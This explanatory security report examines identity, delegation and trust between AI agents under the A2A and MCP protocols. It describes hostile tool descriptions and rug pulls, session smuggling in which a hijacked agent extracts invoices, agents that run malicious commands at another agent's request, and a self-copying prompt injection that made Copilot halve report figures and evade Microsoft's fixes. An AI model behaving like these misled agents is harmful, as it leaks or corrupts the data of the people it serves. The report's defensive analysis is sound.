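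Evidence about an agent's skills has to come from outside its card, such as from a trial delivery, references from other customers or a third-party inspection. Li and colleagues recommend binding verified capabilities to an agent's identity. That would help with skills that someone can test in advance, but it would help less if the agent behaved well during the test and changed afterwards, because the card and its signature could stay the same.

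A signature also doesn't stop an impostor if the orchestrator accepts unsigned cards, because the impostor can leave it out. In *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) tested a related standard, the Agent Communication Protocol, and traced serious flaws in message integrity and confidentiality to the fact that signing messages is optional.

### The same problem in MCP

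An MCP server's tool descriptions are also free text that the model reads. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues judge that eight of their ten attack classes apply to MCP unchanged. They add that the harm can be greater, because users often install servers as software packages and some tools run locally with the user's privileges.

Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, a security research team, describes hostile servers that register tools under names identical or similar to those of legitimate tools. If the furniture maker connects such a server alongside its wiki server, the model may send a search to the hostile one. The team also warns that a tool can define its inputs so that the model includes extra data, such as the conversation so far. The search might work normally while the attacker collects everything the clerk has typed.

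A tool's description can also change after someone has approved it. When a user first connects a server, the application may list its tools and ask for permission. The server can later send different descriptions, and MCP allows it to update its list of tools during a session. *Deep Dive MCP and A2A Attack Vectors for AI Agents* lists these changes, known as rug pulls, as a risk of both MCP and A2A. An application can store a hash of each approved description and ask again when the hash no longer matches, but this won't detect a change in the tool's behaviour if the description stays the same.

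Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. A developer with no connection to Postmark published an MCP server named postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that the first 15 versions had worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added a line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's address.

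People chose the package by its name and reputation, and the assistants that used it sent the emails they were supposed to send, so the attack didn't have to deceive a language model. Reviewing the code of each new version could have revealed the extra recipient, but scanning the tool descriptions for hostile instructions would not have. A company that stayed on an earlier version would not have been affected.

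Koi Security guessed from about 1,500 weekly downloads that some 300 organisations were using the package. Downloads are a poor measure of use because automated systems often fetch the same package repeatedly, so the number of victims is uncertain. The developer removed the package from npm after the discovery, but copies already installed would have kept forwarding companies' mail until someone uninstalled them.

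## How attackers act under a genuine agent's or user's identity

The furniture maker could confirm the haulier's address by phone, check the signature on its agent card, refuse every other agent, and still be dealing with an attacker. Those checks establish which identity is making a request, but they don't help if an attacker controls that identity, for example by breaking into the haulier's agent or tricking an employee into approving the attacker's own agent. The receiving system then gives the attacker the access that the trusted party is entitled to.

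### An email address as proof of identity

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use for IT support and other internal requests. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, accepts messages from outside applications such as Slack, so an employee can order a laptop without logging in to ServiceNow. Virtual Agent therefore has to check that a message comes from an approved application and then identify the employee who wrote it.

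In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni reported that a group of connections ServiceNow had added for AI agents had weak checks on the identity of both applications and employees. An application proved its identity with a secret string, but ServiceNow had shipped the same string to every customer. The software identified employees by email address alone. Anyone who had the string could send requests as any user whose address they knew, without a password or a second login step.

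On its own, this impersonation did little harm. An attacker could message the IT support staff in an administrator's name, but the replies went to a preset address where the attacker couldn't read them. The AI agents made the flaw serious. Costello found that the same interface could start any active agent that the impersonated user had permission to run, even if the company had never made it available in a chat channel. One example agent, which ServiceNow supplied to every customer, could create records in any database table.

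Costello used it to create a new account with administrator rights, and then logged in. The agent and the administrator role had the same identifiers at every customer, so he didn't have to find them. He couldn't see the new account's identifier because he didn't receive the agent's replies, so he asked the agent to create the account and assign the role in a single request, and the agent filled in the identifier. The agent was carrying out an ordinary request from a user whom ServiceNow had wrongly identified, so Costello never had to deceive a language model.

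On 30 October, a week after AppOmni's report, ServiceNow updated the systems it hosts, and it later removed the example agent. Customers who run their own copy have to install the fixed versions. GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) includes ServiceNow's own severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and a January 2026 assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists no exploitation. The Hacker News (2026) also reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

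The update doesn't fix insecure connections that customers configured themselves. AppOmni recommends requiring a second login step before the software links an outside account to an employee, setting up an approval process for agents, and removing unused agents. Only the second login step would have stopped the impersonation, while the other two limit what an impostor can do afterwards.

### Consent to a deceptive agent

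In BluePhishing, the victim knowingly approves an agent but is mistaken about who controls it. The attack targets Microsoft Entra, the identity service behind Microsoft 365, which can give AI agents their own accounts. A developer creates a blueprint, a template that defines an agent's configuration, credentials and permissions. Each organisation has a separate area in Entra, called a tenant, and one blueprint can supply agents to many tenants.

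Researchers at the security company Proofpoint developed the attack, which IlSoftware.it's *BluePhishing, il phishing cambia bersaglio* describes as follows:

1. The attacker creates a blueprint in their own tenant and keeps its credentials.
2. The attacker sends an employee or administrator a link that asks for consent to the agent.
3. If the victim accepts, Entra creates a local representative of the blueprint, called a blueprint principal, in the victim's tenant.
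4. The attacker uses the blueprint's credentials to create agent identities there. These can inherit the permissions that the attacker configured, and the attacker obtains tokens for them to reach company data.

According to Microsoft's documentation, every blueprint principal automatically gets permission to create agent identities. The attack therefore uses Entra as Microsoft designed it, and the only failure is the victim's mistake.

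How much the attacker gains probably depends on who approves the access. SC Media's *OAuth token abuse* explains that an employee who lets an ordinary application read mail exposes only her own mailbox, while access to every mailbox requires an administrator's consent. If agents follow the same rule, an attacker would need an administrator at the furniture maker, rather than a clerk, to approve access to everyone's messages.

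Press reports disagree about whether criminals use the technique. The headline of *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents to get access*, by Fadilpašić (2026), suggests that they do. But IlSoftware.it states that Proofpoint's research is a technical analysis built on a proof of concept, not a report of a criminal campaign.

An earlier demonstration, Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (2025), used an agent to deliver the request for consent. The attacker builds an agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for creating agents. Microsoft hosts the agent at a genuine Microsoft address, so an employee who checks the address before clicking would find nothing wrong with it. The agent's login button leads the victim to a deceptive consent request, and the agent then forwards the victim's token to the attacker.

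A company can also be exposed after it approves an honest supplier's agent. Compass Security (2026) explains that the blueprint holds the credentials, while the agent identities made from it hold the permissions. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) demonstrates that an attacker who takes over a supplier's blueprint can add a credential to it, then log in as any agent made from it in any customer's tenant. The attack requires no mistake by the customer, who may see no new consent request.

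To clean up after a deceptive consent, an administrator has to remove the blueprint principal as well as the suspicious agent identity. Otherwise, the principal can create another identity, and according to IlSoftware.it one blueprint can produce up to 250.

Finding out what the agents could do may be harder. In tests, Proofpoint found inherited permissions that appeared only in the tokens, not in Entra's administration pages or in Microsoft Graph, the interface that audit tools query. Semperis, an identity security company, describes two recent additions to the beta version of Graph that list inherited permissions. These may partly solve the problem, but only for companies whose audit tools read them.

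Proofpoint advises companies to restrict employees' ability to consent to unverified outside agents. Datadog Security Labs also recommends limiting who can modify the company's own blueprints and reviewing the permissions of agents created from outside blueprints. At the furniture maker, an employee who wants a new agent might have to ask an administrator, which is slower but leaves the decision to someone who can look up the publisher.

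### Tokens that outlast a password change

A token works for whoever holds it, so an attacker can steal one without using a deceptive agent. Criminals already do this on a large scale. In the two campaigns described here, attackers took tokens from people's accounts, but an assistant that reads a clerk's mail holds a token with similar permissions.

Both campaigns abused a sign-in method for devices such as printers and smart televisions, which can't easily handle a password prompt. The device shows a short code, and the user enters it on a Microsoft page and signs in. An attacker requests a code and persuades the victim to enter it, and Microsoft then issues the tokens to the attacker. A second login step doesn't prevent this, because the victim completes it on the genuine page.

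According to The Hacker News' *The New Phishing Click* (2026), a criminal service named EvilTokens started in February 2026 and compromised more than 340 organisations within five weeks. Its tokens gave access to the victim's mail, files, calendar and contacts. They remained valid for weeks or months, depending on the organisation's settings, even if the victim changed their password.

In a November 2026 campaign, the attacker also used the stolen tokens to register new devices with the victims' employers. Help Net Security's *Hackers plant rogue devices in Microsoft Entra ID across 305 organizations* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress found 468 such devices, tied to 326 users. Each registration produced another token, which survived a password change and could satisfy rules that admit only registered devices. Huntress advises administrators to delete the device, end the user's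 sessions and reset their credentials.

A company can't rely on security alerts to detect this. Of the organisations with a rogue device, 36 had connected Microsoft's Defender security software to Huntress. Defender raised an incident for 25 of their 47 victims.

A stolen token does more damage when its permissions are broader than the task requires, as they often are for AI tools. A tool that summarises meetings may ask for permission to read all of the user's mail, including attachments. The Hacker News describes a finance employee who connects such a tool to her mailbox, a second tool to the company's shared drive and a third to the customer database. She approves each one separately, so nobody decides whether the combination is acceptable.

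An agent can also take credentials from the platform it runs on. NCN Online's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Identifies Security Risks in Google Cloud* describes a demonstration on Vertex AI, Google's service for building and running agents. The researchers' agent looked legitimate, but it extracted its own credentials and used them to reach other parts of the cloud environment. An attacker would first have to get a hostile agent onto the platform or compromise an existing one.

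Narrower permissions reduce the damage in all these cases. If the furniture maker's assistant had a token that could read only the invoice folder, someone who stole it would get the invoices but not the clerk's mail. The assistant would also be less useful, because it could no longer find the supplier's email explaining a late delivery.

### Hostile messages in an open session

An attacker who controls a trusted agent may not need a token for the company's data, because the company's own assistant may fetch the data for them. Over A2A, two agents can exchange several messages about one task, and each can take earlier messages into account. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 calls the abuse of such a conversation "agent session smuggling". *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Underhill, 2025) describes it as a malicious agent covertly adding harmful instructions to an ongoing exchange.

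Suppose an attacker has taken over the timber supplier's agent. The clerk's assistant asks it whether last month's payment has arrived. The agent asks for the invoice number, which is reasonable. It then asks for the last five invoices, to rule out a mix-up, and for the name of the person who approves payments. Finally, it confirms that the payment has arrived. If the assistant shows the clerk only this last message, she gets a correct answer but doesn't learn that her assistant also disclosed the invoices and the approver's name.

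Unlike a poisoned document, which is fixed once the assistant retrieves it, a hostile agent can adapt to each reply. If the assistant refuses to send invoices, for example, the agent can ask for the amounts instead. The attacker therefore gets several attempts within one task and can split the attack across messages.

The attack requires a hostile agent that the assistant already deals with, and an assistant that has useful data or tools. Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A itself. The technique exploits trust that builds up during a conversation, so it would affect any protocol that remembers recent messages. There is therefore no faulty version of A2A to replace, and Unit 42, whose parent company sells protection for AI systems, recommends three precautions:

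- A person approves critical actions.
- The assistant verifies the other agent, for example through a signed agent card.
- Software checks whether each message still fits the original task.

Verification would expose an impostor but not the supplier's hijacked agent, which really is the supplier's agent. The relevance check would catch a sudden request to buy shares, but a request for invoices fits a conversation about payments. Human approval is the most likely of the three to stop the theft in this example, provided the clerk sees which files the assistant is about to send. If she learns from the prompt only that the supplier needs more information, she would know too little to refuse.

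Forged messages from someone outside the conversation are easier to stop. Louck and colleagues describe a replay attack, in which the attacker captures a valid message and sends it again. A repeated delivery order could bring the furniture maker two lorries. The signature on the copy is still valid, as with an outdated wiki page, so each message also needs a unique number or a short expiry time so the receiver can reject repeats.

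Such protections fail if one entry point lacks them. Louck and colleagues tested CORAL, another agent communication framework, and found that it validated messages well and kept sessions separate, but the gateway through which agents connected had authentication and authorisation failures. They assessed A2A only from published literature, so their study doesn't show how A2A software would perform in the same tests.

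### Requests from other agents

Session smuggling works only if the receiving model does what the other agent asks. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), by Lupinacci and colleagues, tested whether models would run a malicious command at another agent's request. The receiving agent had access to a terminal, a tool for running commands on a computer, and every model tested ran the command.

The attacker needed no prompt injection or other trick to overcome the model's safety training. The researchers built the agent the same way as in their other experiments, and attribute the result to the trust that agents place in one another. The design of multi-agent systems encourages this trust. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), agents under an orchestrator carry out its instructions without checking them independently.

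The 100% rate is a share of the models tested, so it shows how widespread the weakness was among them. It doesn't measure the chance that a particular request will succeed, which would require many attempts with each model. The rate alone also doesn't show that models obey agents more readily than users. Showing that would require testing an identically worded command from a user and from an agent, and finding a lower success rate for the user.

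Some of this compliance also comes from the agent's normal role. An agent with a terminal is built to run commands, and in many systems all its work comes from an orchestrator, so it would be useless if it challenged every request. The model usually can't tell whether the orchestrator is relaying the user's instructions or an attacker's, because both arrive as text from the same sender.

The experiment dates from July 2025, and newer models may refuse more often. A company can also avoid relying on the model's judgement by using software around the terminal that allows a short list of commands and blocks the rest, whoever asks for them.

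### What the log shows afterwards

An attacker who uses a genuine agent's or user's identity appears in the ordinary log as that agent or user. The table shows what investigators at the furniture maker would probably find after each kind of attack.

| Attack | Name in the log | Who was really behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation by email address | An administrator | Someone who knew the administrator's address |
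| Deceptive consent | An agent that an employee approved | The owner of the blueprint |
| Stolen token | The employee | The thief |
| Session smuggling | The company's own assistant | The supplier's hijacked agent |

Other details can still expose the attacker. In the November campaign, every rogue device reported the same outdated version of Windows and lacked the usual hardware identifiers. Huntress recommends searching for both signs. For agents in Entra, Microsoft says the sign-in log shows whether an account belongs to an agent and, if so, which type. The audit log, however, records the creation of an agent identity as "Create service principal", a general term for the accounts that applications use, so an administrator who searches that log for "agent" could miss it.

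Many companies let an assistant reach the file server through one shared service account, whichever employee is using it, so the server's log doesn't name the employee. Suppose the log shows that this account opened the board's minutes. The entry would be identical whether a clerk or a sales manager had asked the assistant for the minutes, or an attacker had stolen the account's password and bypassed the assistant. No analysis of that log can separate these cases, because the server never received the information that distinguishes them.

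Investigators could compare the entry's time with the assistant's own record of requests. If the staff make 3,000 requests in an eight-hour day, the assistant handles about six a minute. If the two systems' clocks may differ by up to 30 seconds either way, about six requests could match the entry. More could match if tasks run for several minutes before opening a file. If none of the requests seems to fit, a thief may have used the account directly, or the assistant's record may have a gap.

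To avoid this, the assistant has to pass the user's identity to the file server along with its own, and the server has to record both. The furniture maker would then know that the assistant opened the minutes during a task for the clerk. Investigators would also need the assistant's log of retrieved texts to tell whether she had asked for the minutes or the assistant had followed instructions in a hostile email.

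## Proving which agent is calling and on whose behalf

When the clerk asks about last month's payment, her AI assistant sends the question to the timber supplier's agent, which looks up invoice 4417 in the supplier's ledger through an MCP server. Unless both programs pass on evidence of who started the task, the server can record only that the supplier's agent called.

Suppose the clerk has an account on the supplier's customer portal, which lets her view invoices and payments, place orders and change the delivery address. Each program that handles her question can then check who is calling and whether she gave the caller permission.

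### Identifying the programs

When a browser connects to a website over HTTPS, usually only the website presents a certificate. With mutual TLS, both sides present one, so the supplier's agent can tell which program is calling before it reads the question.

The furniture maker has to give its assistant a certificate without leaving a long-lived key in a file that an attacker could copy. An open standard called SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) addresses this with workload identity, which belongs to a running program instead of a person. When the assistant starts, software on the same machine examines it, for example by checking which packaged image it runs from, and compares the result with a list that administrators maintain. If it finds a match, the assistant gets a certificate with its name, often valid for only about an hour.

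The two companies also have to exchange the public keys used to check each other's certificates. The assistant can then detect an impostor that has no certificate for the supplier's agent. But mutual TLS doesn't identify the user, because every running copy of the assistant typically has the same name, whichever employee it is working for. The certificate also stays valid after the assistant reads a hostile email.

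### Checking the card's signature

The assistant got the agent's address from its card, which the supplier may have signed. A2A uses JSON Web Signatures, a standard format for signing structured data. Two copies of a card can have the same content but different spacing or field order, and so different hashes. The signer therefore converts the card to a canonical form, with sorted fields and no extra spaces, before signing it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that oversees MCP, the signature names a key and gives an address for it, and the verifier fetches the key from that address to check the signature.

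An attacker could exploit that last step by signing a copied card with their own key and giving that key's address. The signature would be mathematically valid, so the assistant needs a list of keys or key addresses it accepts for the supplier. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* recommends such a trust policy, including a rule for revoked keys.

According to *Card Signing*, in the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, a signature on an agent's card exposes a changed address, a removed login requirement or an added capability.

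### Limiting a stolen token

The assistant now needs a token for the clerk's payment records. Under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for delegating access, the clerk logs in to the supplier's authorisation server and approves the request. The server then issues the token to the assistant.

An ordinary token works for anyone who holds it, at any service that accepts it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) limits where a token works by requiring the application to name the intended server when it requests one. That server must reject tokens that the authorisation server did not issue for it. If the ledger server leaked a token, a thief could not use it at the supplier's order system.

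This protection works only if the authorisation server supports tokens for a named recipient. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, reports that both steps are still widely skipped, although the first has been mandatory since June 2025.

A thief could still use the token at its intended recipient. To prevent this, the authorisation server can bind the token to a key. One method is DPoP, an OAuth extension in which the assistant creates a key pair and the token includes a hash of the public key. For every request, the assistant signs a short statement containing the time, the target address and a unique number. Someone who copies the token from a log cannot produce this statement without the private key. A server that stores the unique numbers can also reject a replayed request.

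Key binding fails if the attacker controls the assistant, because the assistant can then sign whatever the attacker wants to send. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, describes a vault that holds credentials and gives the agent only a reference to them. The model can't reveal a token it never received, but a hostile instruction could still lead it to request an action that uses the token.

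### Naming both the clerk and the agent

According to *AI Identity*, companies that apply unmodified OAuth to agents end up with one of two bad arrangements. Either the agent reuses the user's own token, so the supplier's log shows only the clerk, or it has a fixed key with broad access, so the log shows only the agent.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, recommends a token that contains both identities. OAuth token exchange provides a way to obtain one. At each step, an agent presents the token it received to the authorisation server and gets a new one for the next service. This is a simplified version of the token that the supplier's agent sends to the ledger server:

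```
{
  "sub": "clerk",
  "act": {
    "sub": "supplier-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "furniture-assistant" }
  },
  "aud": "ledger-server",
  "scope": "payment-status, invoice 4417",
  "exp": "10:43"
}
```

The first line identifies the user. The outer "act" field identifies the agent acting now, and the inner one identifies the agent that acted before it. The remaining fields give the recipient, the permission and the expiry time.

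The permissions should shrink at each step:

| Holder | Permission |
|---|---|
| Clerk | View invoices and payments, place orders, change the delivery address |
| Assistant | View payments |
| Supplier's agent | View the payment status of invoice 4417 |

If P₀, P₁ and P₂ are the three sets of permissions, then P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀. The authorisation server can enforce this by granting

P_next = P_current ∩ R,

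where R is the set of permissions that the next agent requests. If the supplier's agent requests the payment status and the right to change the delivery address, it gets only the payment status. The token-exchange standard leaves this rule to the authorisation server's own policy, so a careless configuration could issue a broader token than the one it received.

The standard also requires the ledger server to base its decision on the user and the current agent, and to treat earlier agents as information only. So if the supplier has blocked the furniture maker's assistant, the authorisation server has to enforce the block when it issues the token.

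The clerk's name in the token proves that she delegated authority to the assistant, but not that she asked this particular question. For a sensitive action, such as changing the delivery address, the supplier can ask her directly. *AI Identity* describes a method called CIBA, in which the agent sends its request to the identity provider. The provider asks the user to approve the request on a device she has registered, and gives the agent a token only if she agrees.

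### What the checks stop

The table assumes the assistant knows the supplier's certificate and signing key in advance, rejects unsigned cards, and uses tokens with narrow permissions. "Limits" means the attack can still work but does less damage.

| Attack | Mutual TLS | Signed card | Token for one recipient | Key-bound token | Token naming user and agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied card with a changed address | Stops | Stops | Limits | Limits | No effect |
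| Stolen token | No effect | No effect | Limits | Stops | Limits |
| Replayed message | Limits | No effect | Limits | Stops | No effect |
| False skill claim | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Genuine agent misled by a document | No effect | No effect | Limits | No effect | Limits |

None of the checks tests an agent's skills. A misled agent passes every identity check because its certificate, key and token are all genuine. If a hostile email leads the assistant to request a new delivery address, the request will fail if the token covers only payments. But the supplier's token limits only what the assistant can do at the supplier, not what it sends there, so the supplier's agent, if hijacked, could still get it to disclose the furniture maker's files.

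### Authenticated delegation

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed one of the main designs for naming both parties. It extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a standard that adds user login to OAuth, and uses three tokens:

- The user's ID token is the one that services already use for ordinary logins.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
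- The delegation token, which the user signs, authorises that agent to act for her. It contains references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes, along with its scope and expiry time.

Because of these references, an attacker could not attach the clerk's delegation token to a different agent. A service that trusts the identity provider can check all three tokens.

Deciding what to put in the scope is harder. South and colleagues distinguish task scoping, which restricts what an agent may do, from resource scoping, which restricts the data and tools it may use. They recommend resource scoping as the foundation because ordinary software can enforce a list of folders, while a task such as "sort out the late payment" has no clear boundary. Even if someone tricks the model, the file server still blocks access to any folder that isn't on the list.

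Few employees would write such a list by hand, so in the proposed workflow the user states the limits in plain language, a model translates them into formal rules, and the user reviews the result. Suppose the clerk allows the assistant to read everything about suppliers except salaries. The model might exclude the folder named "Payroll" but miss the salaries in another named "HR 2026". She could easily approve the rules without noticing the gap, especially if she reviews several sets a day. South and colleagues warn of this prompt fatigue and leave the reliability of the translation to future work.

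They don't test the whole design either. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) lists it among several proposals for agent identity that nobody had implemented and evaluated in a real system.

### SAGA's contact policies

Syros and colleagues built and tested their own design, SAGA, in which a central service called the Provider keeps a register of users and their agents. An outside identity service first confirms that each user is a real person. The user then registers an agent, signs its details, and writes a contact policy listing which other agents may contact it.

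The supplier's policy might allow any purchasing agent from the furniture maker to obtain up to ten one-time keys. If several rules match, the most specific one applies. A rule for one named agent therefore overrides a rule for the whole company. When the clerk's assistant wants to ask about the payment,

1. the assistant asks the Provider for permission to contact the supplier's agent;
2. the Provider checks the policy and returns the agent's signed details with a one-time key;
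3. the two agents use that key and the assistant's long-term key to calculate a shared secret;
4. the supplier's agent uses the secret to encrypt a token for the assistant;
5. the assistant attaches the token to each request until it expires or reaches its limit.

The Provider takes no part in the conversation after step 2. The token also contains the assistant's public key, so a different agent that steals the token can't use it without the assistant's secret keys.

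The limit on requests, Q_max, determines how often the assistant has to return to the Provider. For m requests, the added time is

c(m) = (RTT + t) · ⌈m / Q_max⌉,

where RTT is the time for a message to reach the Provider and come back, and t is the time for the cryptography, which Syros and colleagues measured at 7 milliseconds. The brackets mean rounding up. If RTT is 143 milliseconds, 20 requests with a limit of 10 add 2 × 150 = 300 milliseconds. With a limit of one request per token, they add 3 seconds.

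A higher limit saves time but lets an attacker send more requests. With ten one-time keys and ten requests per token, someone who takes over the assistant could send up to 100 requests before the supplier has to renew the allowance. The supplier could block the assistant earlier if someone noticed the takeover.

Syros and colleagues tested SAGA with eight hostile agents. The system rejected seven, including one with no certificate, one that presented another agent's signed details, and one with a token issued to somebody else. The eighth had a valid token and got through until the token expired. SAGA applies fixed rules in ordinary code, so these tests are good evidence that it enforces them. They are weaker evidence that it would stop real attackers, because the researchers chose attacks that SAGA was designed to handle.

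SAGA added at most 0.6% to the time agents took to schedule a meeting, prepare an expense report or write a blog post. The tasks took between about 28 and 365 seconds, and SAGA added 0.165 seconds to each.

SAGA's contact policies apply only to incoming contact. When the clerk's assistant contacts a hijacked supplier's agent, the supplier's policy restricts the assistant, but the assistant's policy doesn't restrict what the supplier's agent asks for in its replies. SAGA also assumes that attackers cannot impersonate users, which a flaw like ServiceNow's would let them do.

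### When the registry is compromised

SAGA's protection also depends on an honest Provider. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, examined what happens if an attacker controls part of it. Two of the three also worked on SAGA. They carried out several attacks, and describe how a compromised Provider could

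- register users without checking that they are real people;
- give out one-time keys that a contact policy forbids;
- accept a request to shut down a hostile agent and then discard it;
- copy users' email addresses and login details.

Simply running several copies of the Provider protects against crashes, but not against a copy that gives false answers. Laws and colleagues therefore built a version in which a quorum of copies must agree on every operation. Its throughput for the most common requests was only about 1% of SAGA's.

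Two designs with less overhead look for signs of misconduct. One monitors the Provider's network, host and database logs, and the other uses auditing agents that send test requests and check the answers. The first kept about 95% of SAGA's capacity and the second about 85%. Unlike the version with a quorum, they can detect a forbidden contact only after the Provider has allowed it.

A fourth design reserves the slow method for the most sensitive agents. Laws and colleagues report that the design's latency can be as low as twice SAGA's. The supplier could use the slow method for the agent that issues refunds, but not for the one that answers questions about opening hours.

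### Central registries and decentralised identifiers

Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025) argue for a central registry in *Agent Name Service (ANS)*. Their service resembles the internet's domain name system, but an agent's name also includes its protocol, capability, provider and version. Before an agent joins, a registration authority checks the legal entity behind it, and a certificate authority then issues a certificate. When the assistant looks up the supplier's agent, the service verifies the agent's signature and certificate before returning the address.

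In this system, someone other than the supplier has checked that the supplier owns the name. The registry can also revoke a certificate if an attacker steals its key, and registrations expire unless the owner renews them. However, Huang and colleagues support the design mainly with a threat analysis, which is weaker evidence than SAGA's tests. They also leave much to a governing body, which would register names and decide, for example, whether two similar names can coexist.

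The certificate doesn't prove that an agent has the capability stated in its name. Huang and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which could let an agent prove that it has an ability without revealing the data behind it. This may work for some technical properties, but it would not show that a haulier will deliver 40 tables on time.

Whoever runs a central registry can exclude an agent and, in SAGA, can see which agents contact each other. Decentralised identifiers avoid this by letting owners create their identities and control them with their own keys. South and colleagues describe verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that the holder can present without always going through one identity provider. With such a credential, the assistant could prove that it acts for an employee of the furniture maker without disclosing her name or job title.

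Vaziry, Rodriguez Garzon and Küpper (2025), in *Towards Multi-Agent Economies*, put agent cards on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together. Each card is part of a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain. Anyone can add and read cards, but only a card's owner can change it, and no single company can remove it. The contract can also receive payments, and Vaziry and colleagues propose using the number and frequency of payments to measure an agent's reputation.

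This arrangement protects a card after it is published but doesn't establish who published it. An impostor could add a card under a name resembling the supplier's, and the blockchain would protect it just as it does the genuine one. The impostor could also build a reputation by repeatedly paying their own agent from other accounts. The money would return to them, so they would pay only the transaction fees.

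Decentralised identity can also fail in the surrounding software. CORAL, whose gateway Louck and colleagues found insecure, uses decentralised identifiers and blockchain wallets.

A central registry works better when the two companies have never dealt with each other, because someone has to check the first claim of identity. Decentralised credentials work better when the companies already know whose statements they trust but don't want to share one provider. South and colleagues favour a mixture in which an ordinary login token carries a verifiable credential with further details about the agent. The furniture maker and its timber supplier may need neither system, since they can exchange keys when they sign a contract.

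### What the standards require in late 2026

The specifications for A2A and MCP contain firm rules, but many of them apply only after a developer has chosen to use the feature.

| Protocol | Mandatory | Optional or recommended |
|---|---|---|
| A2A 1.0 | HTTPS in production; checking each request against the login requirements in the agent's own card | Stating any login requirement; signing the card; checking a signature |
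| MCP, July 2026 | Where a server uses authorisation: tokens for one recipient, and a published description of how to obtain them | Authorisation itself |

The A2A requirements come from AI Era's *A2A Protocol*, an unofficial guide that quotes the specification. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe authentication in A2A as optional, which is compatible with the rule about checking requests because an agent has nothing to check if its card lists no login requirement. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that A2A's software kits include functions for signing and verifying cards, so the remaining work is mostly deciding whom to trust.

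Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) made authorisation optional, and WorkOS confirms that it remained so in the July 2026 revision. Under the specification, servers that run on the user's computer and communicate directly with the application should take their credentials from the local environment instead of following the authorisation rules.

That revision does close some gaps for applications that use several authorisation servers. An application must now store its credentials separately for each server and must not reuse them with another. The Agentic AI Foundation adds that the application must check which server sent a response, if the response states it. Without these checks, a hostile authorisation server might trick the application into sending it a secret meant for an honest one.

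The MCP rules build on OAuth 2.1 and on a new way for applications to identify themselves, both of which the specification cites as Internet-Drafts. These are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) that anyone can submit and that have no formal standing as standards. Two other drafts are individual submissions. One proposes agent cards that reveal different details to different callers, and the other, cited in the OpenID Foundation's white paper, adapts OAuth to agents acting for users.

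*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) defines standard fields for an agent's identity and for chains of delegation. Although its subtitle calls it a standard extension, it is one author's proposal and is not binding. The OpenID Foundation's white paper is also non-binding guidance.

In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper for comment on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. A concept paper sets no requirements, so a company could not yet use it to certify a supplier.

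Vendors have not waited for these bodies. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID already lets a company distinguish an agent from the employee it works for. But BluePhishing showed that an agent's account is only as trustworthy as whoever controls it.

### What is known about adoption

Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026) reports that Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live remote MCP servers in May 2026, and that 40.55% of them, about 3,230, exposed tools without authentication. This is the best available figure, but Waxell is a vendor describing someone else's study. The figure also doesn't separate harmless cases, such as a server that offers public weather data, from dangerous ones, such as a server that gives access to a company's ledger.

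Guirao Aguilera and colleagues counted 310 public A2A cards, but their count doesn't show how many providers sign their cards or how many assistants check the signatures.

Other failures are harder to count from outside. A scan can find a server that requires no login, but a researcher needs a valid token to test whether a server accepts tokens meant for another service. Only the server's operator can see whether its log names both the clerk and the assistant.

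## How hostile content spreads through trusted components, and how labels can contain it

An agent that passes every identity check can still repeat what an outsider wrote. Suppose an attacker emails the timber supplier's office a notice falsely saying that the supplier has moved to a new bank. The supplier's connectors copy the email into its document store. When the clerk's assistant asks about last month's payment, the supplier's agent retrieves the notice along with the ledger entry. It replies that the payment has arrived and gives the new account number for future payments.

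The clerk adds the account number to the company wiki, and the assistant later gives it to a colleague.

| Where the false number is | Source that the next reader sees |
|---|---|
| Email in the supplier's mailbox | An unknown sender |
| Reply from the supplier's agent | The supplier |
| Page on the furniture maker's wiki | The clerk |
| Assistant's answer to the colleague | The company wiki |

The attacker never contacted the furniture maker. Each hand-off replaced the source with a more trusted one.

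### Instructions that copy themselves into new documents

A document's origin can also be lost within one company. In Måløy's attack on Copilot for Word, hidden instructions made Copilot halve the figures in a quarterly report and copy the instructions into the new file. To test whether that file could continue the attack, he removed the original market analysis and attached only the infected first-quarter report to a new drafting session. According to The Hacker News, Copilot halved the figures in the second-quarter draft and added the instructions again. A figure that the second report took from the first would be a quarter of its true value.

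Someone investigating the second-quarter report would find the first-quarter one among its sources, but might never learn of the market analysis.

The attack spreads only when a user starts a drafting or editing task with an infected file among the sources. The number of infected files grows only if employees, on average, reuse each one in more than one later document.

Neither of Microsoft's two mitigations stopped this class of attack. Microsoft blocked Måløy's original wording on 3 April 2026, and he got around the block six days later. Microsoft then moved to a newer model, GPT-5.5, on 14 July, but the next day the attack worked even on GPT-5.6, including the copying into new files.

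The attack still worked when Måløy published on 28 July. He withheld the full instructions and reported no use of the technique in the wild. He says the repairs failed because a model has to process hostile text to judge it, so "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection."

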